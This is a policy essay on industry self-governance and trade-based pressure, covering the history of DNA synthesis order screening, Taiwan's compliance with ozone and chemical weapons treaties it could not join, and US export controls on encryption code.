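A few firms screened orders before there was any organised effort to do so. Blue Heron Biotech was among the first, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in the vaccine, and sellers worried that they might abet a serious crime by filling an innocent order.

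Blue Heron and six other companies formed a first consortium in the summer of 2006. They wanted to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible rules before a disaster led to bad ones. The next year they agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers, and *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, records that it gradually became inactive.

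Five German companies had formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) and begun to draft a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with public databases, and a specialist would examine any worrying match. If the specialist confirmed a risk, the seller would fill the order only for a legitimate customer who could show a benevolent purpose (Bionity, *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*). Specialists were expensive, and as the price of DNA fell, their wages took up a growing share of sellers' revenue.

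In August 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, DNA2.0 of California and GeneArt of Germany, proposed screening orders without the specialists. Their software would only compare orders with a prepared list of dangerous sequences, which would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had helped write the German code, told *Nature* that the industry now had "a standards war that is a race to the bottom". He reasoned that one company with a lower standard can push the others to adopt it.

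The race didn't happen. Critics objected that the cheap method was weaker than what many firms already did, and by September its sponsors had withdrawn it. The IASB finished its code on 3 November, and its five members pledged to adopt it. Maurer planned to invite all the other firms and said that if enough joined "the war will be over", according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. Most of the big firms never joined. On 19 November, DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced their own body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol closely resembled the IASB's code and kept review by a human expert. The strict standard had won, even though the IGSC included the two companies that had opposed it.

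*Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer, 2012) uses an economic model based on two fears to explain why competitors might agree to the more expensive rule. The first is that a company may be liable for the damage if somebody uses its product in an attack. The second is that governments may respond to an attack with rules so heavy that they suppress the technology and the profits of the industries that depend on it. Those rules would hurt even the most careful seller if the attack were traced to a careless one, so every firm has a reason to want its competitors to screen.

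Circumstances also helped. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) finds that self-governance is rare, and more likely where the industry is small, the danger is obvious and a government seems ready to intervene. All three conditions held in November 2009. The US Department of Health and Human Services published its own draft guidance eight days after the consortium's announcement.

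GeneArt and DNA2.0 had therefore given up a method they preferred. This is evidence of what they promised, but it is little evidence of how well they screened afterwards.

### What happens to an order

The founders' announcement, still on the website of ATUM (formerly DNA2.0), lists five duties (*World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*). Members must screen the sequence, screen the customer, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and obey the relevant laws. The consortium has revised the details several times, most recently in September 2024.

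Software first compares the complete sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and with at least one large public collection, such as the US National Institutes of Health's GenBank. It also translates the sequence into the protein it would produce and compares that with known proteins. The consortium draws its database from official lists of controlled pathogens, including the US list and that of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls, and must update it every year.

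The company also checks the customer. Every buyer gives an institution, delivery address, country, telephone number and email address, and the company looks for the name on government lists of banned persons. If the order includes genes from a regulated pathogen, the company also verifies the buyer independently and asks what the DNA is for. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* quotes the protocol's rule that these genes go only to genuine laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". The protocol's current version advises staff to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent. Members may not sell genes from regulated pathogens to a reseller who won't identify the final user.

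When the software flags an order, a human expert reviews it and accepts it, accepts it subject to more questions for the customer, or rejects it. Under American guidance, companies with unresolved doubts should call the nearest FBI weapons of mass destruction coordinator. That call is hard for a business to make because customers expect it to keep their research confidential.

The company keeps its screening records for at least eight years. The US guidance of 2010 recommended the same period because prosecutors have eight years to bring a charge of possessing biological agents without a peaceful reason. The 2023 version recommends only three, so the private rule is stricter on this point.

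The protocol has no outside monitor like the one Geneva Call provides for armed groups, so each company vouches for itself. Blue Heron, now part of Eurofins, promises on its website that if it stops complying it will update its statement "as soon as possible" (Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron's *Sequence Screening*). There is also no agreed test for the screening software. A consortium working group concluded in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* that accuracy is hard to assess when nobody has settled what counts as dangerous. The group became a separate body in 2024 to work on the problem, and by mid-2026 it had published a plan but no test.

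### Where the 80 per cent comes from

The figure for the consortium's market share dates from the day it launched. European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) reported that the five founders "together represent an 80% share of the synthetic DNA market", and the trade magazine GEN that they made 80% of all synthesised genes. Both were covering the founders' announcement, and neither gave an independent count.

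The two versions mean different things, because five firms could well have made 80% of the genes but far less of the DNA. Whole genes were a small part of the DNA trade at the time. Most sellers dealt in short strands, which companies reportedly did not screen then because of false alarms. The figure is also 17 years old. The consortium has added members since, including the large Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, and new competitors and benchtop machines have changed the market.

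The Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke accepted screening even though China has no national guidance asking for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes this partly to the appeal of American customers whose funders require screening. Both companies attest that they screen, but their attestations don't show how they handle orders from countries that are indifferent to screening.

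### The free-rider problem

A firm that doesn't screen gets the benefit of a trusted industry without paying for it. Take two sellers who can each make a certain gene for $90. One screens, at an average cost of $5 per order, and so has to charge at least $95. The other can charge $94, take the customer and keep $4. If the cost of making the gene then falls to $40 while an expert's time costs the same, screening goes from adding about 6% to the bill to adding 12.5%. (These prices are invented, but the trend is real. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents told it that screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of short strands.)

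The security problem is worse than the commercial one. Suppose there are ten sellers of equal size and nine of them screen perfectly. The industry then screens 90% of its orders, but a determined buyer needs only the one lax seller and will find it within ten attempts.

Reporting refused orders improves these odds. If each refusal has a one-in-five chance of leading police to the buyer, a buyer who tries the ten sellers in random order has about a 55% chance of being caught before reaching the lax one. A buyer who already knows which seller is lax avoids this risk. This is why Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want rules and disclosures that leave a criminal unsure which companies might let an order through. They work for Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, which hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of companies will screen both orders and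 customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. This secrecy also makes it harder for honest customers to see which sellers are careless.

Governments also face a free-rider problem. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) observes that states hesitate to regulate because they don't want to handicap their own companies, and argues that free, automated screening software could remove that excuse. It suggests that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention may oblige members to require screening once it costs nothing, which is a bold reading of a general clause. Free software also doesn't reduce the cost of finding out who the customer is.

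Under the voluntary system, a company that refused to screen lost very little. Its reputation might suffer somewhat and it might face greater liability if something went wrong, but in an ordinary year it had lower costs. The public would bear most of the harm from an attack, and the companies that had screened would share the blame.

### The 1918 influenza test

In May 2024, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, reported that they had tried to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 providers. Of these, 36 shipped the fragments. According to DC Journal, the 36 included 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test, and only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The results reflect how companies screened orders in October 2023.

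These counts imply that 24 of the 25 non-members (96%) also shipped, compared with 92% of members. One more refusal by a non-member would have made the rates about equal. Membership made no visible difference in this test, though it might in others, such as a plain order from a stranger with no institutional affiliation.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer. The objection has some merit, because a protocol that allows sales to legitimate researchers should allow sales to MIT, and the test doesn't show that the companies would have filled the same orders for an unknown buyer. But one company did ask for proof of approval, and the other 37 could have done the same. If the members did follow the protocol, the result suggests that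 the protocol is too weak.

Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Esvelt helped found an organisation that offers a competing screening system. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the companies "don't want to sell harmful DNA to anyone who isn't authorized," but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. The sales were legal, and he did not mainly blame carelessness. Companies can ask customers for a certificate but can't create the authority to issue it.

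### AI-designed proteins and a software repair

A second test, published in *Science* in October 2025, went better for the companies. Researchers from Microsoft, two DNA sellers and several security organisations found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce harmful designs that some screening software missed. They then helped develop a fix. Epstein and colleagues report that the software flagged all but 3% of the designs on a second attempt.

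The remaining 3% is still a gap, and design tools will improve. But the episode shows an advantage of screening at the point of sale. Once a seller updates its software, the fix applies from the next order, whether or not the customer wants it. The developer of an open-weight model can't force a fix onto copies people already have. However, the screening update only helps at sellers that screen orders and install it.

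### Governments as buyers

In December 2006, before the consortium existed, a US advisory board on biosecurity proposed using public money to spread screening. It recommended that the government let its researchers buy only from companies that met common standards, so that access to federally funded customers would reward compliance. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Five years later, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that companies were widely following the guidance, and repeated the advice about funding. It argued that a purchasing condition would give companies a strong reason to comply because recipients of federal money were such a large share of American customers.

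In 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life-science funding that researchers buy synthetic DNA from providers that, by their own declaration, screened orders. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and the August deadline for the new version passed without one. For more than a year some researchers did not know which rules applied to them.

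A much stricter replacement came on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers may buy DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will verify the screening software and send suppliers test orders to see what gets through. Suppliers must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

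This closes two gaps in the voluntary system, since an independent party now checks and refusal has consequences. The American biologist Drew Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to comments from *Science* relayed in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is less impressed, noting that the policy applies only in the United States and that it encourages makers of benchtop machines to buy back those already in use but doesn't require it. NIST has also received a lot of work without a matching budget.

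A larger gap is that the policy covers only recipients of federal research money. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but it doesn't have to, and one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins, writing shortly before the policy appeared, estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and argue that rules for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The second figure assumes that foreign sellers will screen all their customers, not only the American ones. Large firms may do so because a single system is simpler to run, but a small firm that sells nothing to the United States would be under no pressure from US rules to screen.

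Other governments have done less so far. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American text and asks sellers to have customers update their details every 18 months, but it has no means of enforcement. The European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

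US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover all companies selling to American customers, regardless of who pays for the order, and would include audits and adversarial tests (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The House has its own bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers called for mandatory screening. Neither bill had become law by mid-November.

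### Did the voluntary code hasten the law or hold it up?

Industries rarely ask for regulation, but the consortium's history helps explain why this one did. A company that already pays for screening gains when the law makes its cheaper rivals pay too. Governments could also copy the voluntary rules, having seen in practice which checks a company could afford to run. The new American policy uses the consortium's eight-year period for keeping records, and a 2022 California law directs the state's universities to consider the consortium's criteria when they buy DNA. The German firms had intended this from the start, describing their code as a benchmark on which regulation could build.

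Self-regulation may have delayed stricter rules. The advisory board recommended a purchasing condition in 2006, but one will not be fully in force until 2027. Some of the founders had organised partly to prevent laws they thought clumsy. Once most large sellers were screening, there was no obvious emergency, and in 2010 Gronvall argued that the government should resist calls for anything stricter than voluntary guidance. When Maryland considered a compulsory scheme in 2021, a state technology association opposed it, arguing that the federal government should handle the issue, and the sponsors withdrew the bill.

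But officials had their own reasons to wait. The advisory board found that scientists did not agree on how to identify a dangerous sequence, and a National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. A law written then might have made a bad definition hard to change. The government, not the companies, caused the most recent delay when a new administration withdrew its predecessor's rule and took 18 months to write another. That could happen again, because the present policy is also an executive one. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warns that such reversals weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening, and asks Congress to put the requirement into law.

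The voluntary code probably did more to prepare the law than to obstruct it, at least until 2015 or so. After that, the argument that it delayed the law gets stronger. The government had been told that compliance was widespread and that it could make compliance nearly universal through its own purchasing, yet it left the guidance unchanged for another eight years. Evidence of gaps in the screening might have led it to act sooner, but the consortium had set no common public test that could have revealed them, and no agency had sent the companies trial orders to check.

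## Taiwan's chemical industries: following treaties it was not allowed to sign

A DNA company that refused to screen its orders could still sell to most of the world. Two treaties on chemicals, by contrast, make it more expensive to stay outside by restricting their members' trade with non-members. The European Union also uses this method, called conditional access, when it requires AI developers to follow its rules in order to sell there. Taiwan is an unusual test of the method because it could change its conduct but could not join the treaties to end the restrictions.

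The government in Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971, when the General Assembly gave it to the People's Republic, which regards Taiwan as one of its provinces. The Secretary-General follows the Assembly's view of who represents China when deciding who may join most UN treaties, so Taiwan cannot join them. Taiwan's exporters still had to care what the treaties required. Around 1990, exports were worth about two-fifths of the island's output, and roughly a third of them went to the United States.

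### The ozone treaty's rules on trade

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic and don't burn, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans and used them to clean circuit boards. But they drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their use of CFCs, and later revisions required developed countries to stop by the end of 1995. The treaty also covers halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and HCFCs, which are substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone.

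Article 4 of the Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from "any State not party" in 1990 and to stop exporting to such states in 1993. An accounting rule reinforced the export ban. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but since 1993 members have not been able to subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and shipped 30 to a non-member would therefore be counted as consuming 100 tonnes, not 70. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporting countries a reason to press their customers to join.

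The article also covers finished goods. Members drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, including car air conditioners, refrigerators and insulation boards. The list took effect on 27 May 1992, according to HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), and members then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members. For Taiwan's electronics firms, the bigger danger was a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards washed in solvent. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board how it was cleaned. At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, members asked a technical panel to study the idea (UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992)), and a year later they decided it was not feasible.

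Paragraph 8 of the article lets members trade normally with a non-member state if a meeting of the members finds that the state complies fully with the limits, including the ban on trade with other non-members, and the state has submitted data to prove it. Colombia obtained this exemption in Copenhagen before it joined. Other non-member states could get a provisional exemption by submitting their data.

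### What Taiwan did, and how outsiders could tell

Taiwan set up a working group of several ministries in 1989, the year the Montreal Protocol came into force. "We have followed Montreal Protocol regulations since 1989," an official told the Taipei Times (2009), though the first dedicated rules date from 1993. Taiwan's consumption of halons was zero from 1994, and that of CFCs and two solvents from 1996, according to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024). Taiwan thus met the deadlines for developed countries. It received neither the international funding available to developing members nor their extra time, which ran to 2010 for CFCs.

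Taiwan is phasing out HCFCs more slowly, as the treaty allows. It set a baseline of 638 tonnes a year, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. It capped consumption at 65% of that in 2004, 25% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and 0.5%, or about three tonnes, in 2020. The cap falls to zero in 2030. Taiwan's only manufacturer stopped making HCFCs in June 2005. Taiwan also copied Article 4 into its own law. Its *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2017) limit trade to "states or regions" that comply with the Protocol.

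All these figures come from Taiwan's own authorities, and the treaty's institutions had no standing to audit them. But CFCs leak into the air, where anyone can measure them. *Changes in the levels and variability of halocarbons* (Ou-Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2015) compared 109 air samples taken around Taipei in August 1998 with 105 taken in February 2012. Several of the researchers worked for the American government's atmospheric agency. Because CFCs last for decades, they spread almost evenly through the atmosphere, so a city that has stopped releasing them should show nearly the same concentration everywhere. Local leaks would make the samples differ more from one another. The team chose calm days, when leaks would be easiest to detect.

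The standard deviation of the samples, excluding the highest and lowest tenth, fell from 120 to 30 parts per trillion for CFC-12, the gas in older car air conditioners, and from 20 to 5 for CFC-11. For CFC-113, the electronics solvent, it was already only 3 in 1998. By 2012 the air in Taipei resembled that at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, a remote site that scientists use as a global baseline.

The samples are better evidence than a government's own claims, though they cover only one city and measure emissions, which can continue for years after consumption stops. There was also some cheating. Customs officers seized about 30 tonnes of smuggled CFC-12 in 2010, and Ou-Yang and colleagues suspect that illegal supplies helped owners keep old cars running.

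### Whether the trade ban applied to Taiwan

British government files from the early 1990s make the threat from Article 4 look much less certain than it does in the usual explanation for Taiwan's compliance, which is that Taiwan had no choice.

Britain had an interest in continued trade because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned plants on the island. Officials saw two ways to read the treaty's ban on trade with a "State not party". Either Taiwan was not a state, so the ban did not apply to it, or the ban covered anyone who had not joined. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) preferred the first reading, warning that a ban might hurt British business without helping the environment. A Foreign Office speaking note, *Points to make*, records that the United States and Japan had already adopted that reading. The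 European Commission initially took the opposite view.

A third possibility was that China's ratification covered Taiwan. Bradley (1991), in *Hong Kong and the Montreal Protocol*, doubted that Beijing would want this, because Taiwan could then put China in breach of the treaty whenever it liked.

British diplomats went to Copenhagen hoping for a quiet understanding that would hold Taiwan to the limits and let trade continue. Taiwan's representatives apparently spoiled the plan by raising the matter in public. According to the meeting's official report, an observer announced a 30% cut in CFCs "in one area of one country" and asked for the data to go on record. A national delegate objected that a province could not deal directly with the treaty's secretariat. The report names neither speaker, but a Taiwanese research institute attended, and the Foreign & Commonwealth Office complained in *Montreal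 Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) of a public statement by Taiwan at the meeting.

The members could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority, but they would not risk it because British environment officials regarded China's membership as "the jewel in the crown", as Hogwood (1993) reported in *Montreal Protocol*. That left the literal reading, which Barrett (1993), a government lawyer, considered legitimate but not fully in keeping with the treaty's environmental aims in *Montreal Protocol*. She warned that the alternative might be an "unliftable ban", because Taiwan could comply perfectly and still have no way to obtain an exemption.

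Hogwood acknowledged in February 1993 that this reading would remove leverage over Taiwan. The speaking note suggested telling the Taiwanese informally that the reading depended on their good behaviour. By June the Commission had changed most of the wording in its draft law to "any State not party", as Britain wanted. Hong Kong still bans trade in these chemicals with non-members, yet its Environmental Protection Department's *Requirements and Procedure for Application of Environmental Permits/ Licences* says that trade with Taiwan is acceptable.

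So by the time Taiwan phased out CFCs, its largest customer did not think the treaty's ban applied to Taiwan. The threat may still have mattered, because the question was unsettled when Taiwan began preparing in 1989, and a company deciding whether to replace its equipment could not count on a foreign ministry reaching a favourable legal opinion.

### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, leaves less room for interpretation. It sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no peaceful use, and members may not transfer them to non-members. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

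Since 29 April 2000, the treaty has forbidden members to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, except for weak mixtures and some consumer goods. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only if its government certifies the quantity, the user and the peaceful purpose, and promises that nobody will re-export them. The treaty also required members to consider stricter measures after five years, which raised the possibility of a full ban on Schedule 3 trade in 2002.

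Taiwan's officials prepared for that date. *赴美加考察CWC列管丙類化學物質貿易管理制度報告* (陳, 2001) describes a mission to study how the United States and Canada controlled Schedule 3 trade, the third such trip organised by Taiwan's Industrial Development Bureau, which supports manufacturers. By then 143 countries, with more than 90% of the world's population, had joined the Convention, so a firm cut off by member countries had few other places to buy or sell. The members never adopted the full ban.

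With Schedule 2 chemicals, a Taiwanese firm lost almost all its legal foreign suppliers and customers, so it had to find a domestic source or change its process. With Schedule 3 chemicals, it faced paperwork, delay and the risk that a supplier would prefer an easier customer. Three missions abroad suggest that the government took these losses seriously, but don't show how large the losses were. Taiwan had licensed exports of sensitive goods since 1995, and its trade bureau later ran an office for trade security. Two of that office's staff attended a conference on chemical weapons proliferation in Edinburgh, as 陸 and 李 (2019) report in *出席第 16 屆國際戰略性貿易管制與邊境安全會議報告*.

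Taiwan's compliance with the Convention is harder to show than its compliance on CFCs, so confidence in its record rests much more on trust in its authorities. The Convention's inspectors visit plants in member states and have no standing in Taiwan. An invitation from Taipei would raise the question of who was entitled to issue it, since China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs treats the Convention's application in Taiwan as a Chinese matter, alongside Hong Kong and Macao. Members declare their trade in scheduled chemicals every year, so they can compare what they shipped to Taiwan with what Taiwan certified. That might expose a missing import, but not a chemical made and used on the island. Sampling the air in a city park can't show what happens inside a closed chemical plant either.

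### Other reasons to comply

American law also put pressure on Taiwan's exporters. From 1990 the United States taxed imported goods that contained CFCs or had been made with them, and from 1993 it required warning labels on such goods. These measures applied whether or not the exporting country had joined the treaty, and they covered products such as circuit boards washed with CFCs, which the treaty's members had decided not to restrict. The United States was also willing to punish Taiwan over treaties the island couldn't sign. In 1994 it banned imports of Taiwanese wildlife products because of Taiwan's trade in tiger and rhinoceros parts.

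Substitutes were also cheaper than industry had predicted. The OECD cites American case studies in which many industries gave up CFCs faster or at lower cost than expected. The chairman of the treaty's scientific and technical panels told the Copenhagen meeting that the worldwide phase-out was about three years ahead of schedule. The Taipei samples fit this explanation, because the solvent that factories could replace disappeared well before the gas in cars. They fit the trade explanation equally well, since electronics makers had the most exports to lose.

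Taiwan also wanted recognition, as did the armed groups that signed Geneva Call's deeds. In Copenhagen, it wanted this enough to make a public statement that damaged its chances of a trade settlement. Its officials have continued to attend the treaty's meetings as observers for a non-governmental organisation, partly to publicise Taiwan's results.

Taiwan's handling of HFCs gives a rough idea of how much these other motives achieve. HFCs replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone, but they warm the climate, and in 2016 the Protocol's members agreed to cut them. The treaty's ban on HFC trade with non-members does not begin until 2033, yet Taiwan announced HFC rules in February 2025, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025). The 2023 draft of those rules called for cuts of 10% by 2029 and 80% by 2045, the treaty's timetable for most developing countries, whereas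 Taiwan had kept to the developed countries' dates for CFCs. Recognition and habit were apparently enough to make Taiwan act, but perhaps not as fast as it had when its exports seemed at risk.

### A larger outsider

A threat to cut off trade should change an outsider's behavior if pL > C, where L is what the outsider would lose from a cutoff, p is the chance that members carry out the threat, and C is the cost of complying. If a cutoff would cost a country $100 million and the threat is 30% likely to be carried out, the country should be willing to spend up to $30 million on complying. For Taiwan, L was large and C was falling. The British files show that p can be low even when the outsider's economy is small, because a ban also costs the members who impose it.

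Both problems are worse when the country outside the treaty is large. A country with a big home market loses relatively less from exclusion, and its trading partners lose more by excluding it. China stayed out of the Protocol in 1987 and joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. The trade restrictions may have influenced its decision, but China had enough bargaining power to be paid for joining, while Taiwan complied at its own expense.

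The threat of lost trade can also sway large countries. In 1997 American chemical companies urged a reluctant Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, warning that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The threat worked in the United States because it gave a powerful domestic industry a reason to lobby. It has not worked on Egypt or North Korea, which have never joined. Their governments have security reasons for staying out that outweigh the interests of their chemical firms.

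### Fairness to those who cannot join

Trade restrictions of this kind are meant to push governments to join a treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Cable State 319737* told embassies that wide membership would minimise the need for the ozone restrictions. Taiwan could not join, so it seems unfair to penalise its firms when other governments kept it out.

A non-member that complies with the ozone treaty can earn an exemption, so the treaty's defenders can argue that it rewards conduct as well as membership. Colombia earned an exemption this way. Taiwan also complied, but the exemption required a formal finding about a "State", and China would not let the members receive Taiwan's data separately. Taiwan kept its trade because its partners decided that it was not a state, which was also why it couldn't join. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for compliant non-members, so the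 defenders' argument does not apply to it.

In February 1993, Ian Fletcher, a British trade official, worked out a fairer rule. Taiwan was then applying to join the world trade system, which admits customs territories as well as states. The system forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, and Fletcher argued that a government's policy on CFCs was one of those conditions. Europe could therefore restrict trade with Taiwan if Taiwan failed to control CFCs, on the same terms as with any other non-member. But Europe would be acting outside the Protocol and would have to judge Taiwan by what it did.

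## Encryption code and gun files: export control of what is already published

The US government has twice tried to contain code with export control, a licensing system designed for goods, first for encryption software and later for files for printing guns. Unlike chemicals, code doesn't have to pass through a port where customs officers can stop it. In both disputes the government could prosecute the publisher, who was American, but it had no authority over the foreigners it wanted to keep from using the code.

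### How export law treats information

American export control covers knowledge as well as goods. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and the technical data for making them, as listed on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of many items with civilian uses, and the related "technology" and "software", under the Export Administration Regulations. Under either system, showing controlled data to a foreign colleague counts as an export, even inside the United States.

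The Commerce Department's export rules have a broad exception for published material, called the published exclusion. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without limiting how people pass it on. Placing a copy in an open library, presenting it at a public conference or posting it on a public website is enough. Submitting a manuscript to a journal also qualifies if the author intends it to be published. A short-lived 2025 rule on AI model weights kept the exclusion for weights that anyone could download.

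The exclusion protects scientific exchange and spares officials from guarding what any foreigner can read in a library. Oddly, it also means that an engineer who needs a licence to email a controlled design to one colleague in Germany generally doesn't need one to post the same design for the whole world. Under the State Department's rules, by contrast, posting technical data where foreigners can see it is itself an export and requires permission, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020). Whether someone needs permission to post a file can therefore depend on which department controls it.

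### PGP and the scanned books

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. He gave it to friends, who put it on American computer networks, and copies soon spread abroad. Encryption software was then on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles.

Federal prosecutors in California began investigating in 1993 whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, a crime that could have sent him to prison for years. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then much of the program's development had moved overseas. Volunteers in the Netherlands, New Zealand and elsewhere had helped write a stronger second version, which they released outside the United States in 1992. Americans could legally download it because the law restricted only exports.

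The rules also treated paper differently from disks. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption code but would need a licence for a floppy disk with the same code on it. The following year, MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. When a new version came out in 1997, its American makers sent the code to Europe in printed volumes, and volunteers did the tedious work of scanning thousands of pages and rebuilding the program.

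### Weak encryption for foreign customers

Export control had much more effect on companies. A firm selling a web browser worldwide can't stay anonymous, and it has a business to lose. From 1992 the government offered quick approval for mass-market software if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, therefore produced a version with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

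A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit export version by trying keys on about 120 workstations for eight days. A computer that could test every 40-bit key in one second would need about ten billion billion years to test every key of the 128-bit version.

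Lotus found another way to satisfy the government. From 1996, the export version of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but attached 24 bits of each key to the message in a form that only the National Security Agency could read. The agency then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64.

For several years, most foreign users of popular American software had weak encryption by default. This presumably helped American intelligence agencies, but how much they learned is secret. People who wanted stronger encryption could get it. A free Australian program called Fortify upgraded the export version of Netscape to full strength, and two other Australians wrote a strong encryption library that programmers anywhere could use. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at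 least 167 of them strong. The controls mainly held back people who hadn't thought about encryption, who were probably not the people the government most wanted to watch.

The weak versions also outlasted the policy, because programmers left support for export-grade keys in their software. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using those keys, which left Americans as exposed as anyone else.

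### Bernstein, Junger and the rules of 2000

Two professors challenged the encryption rules in court, arguing that code is speech and that the government can't make people get a licence before they speak. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, federal appeals judge Cheryl Krause (2026) re-examined both cases and found that they decided less than people often assume.

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written. His case depended on the distinction between source code, which programmers write and can read, and object code, the translation that a computer runs. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It found that source code was expression in the field of cryptography, because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It gave no opinion on object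 code. The dissenting judge thought even source code was a tool for building a machine that encrypts messages. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules and the rehearing never happened.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence to send it electronically. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further than the *Bernstein* court and held that the First Amendment protects all source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But the judges said that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a regulation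 is justified. They did not strike down the rules, but sent the case back to the lower court for that decision.

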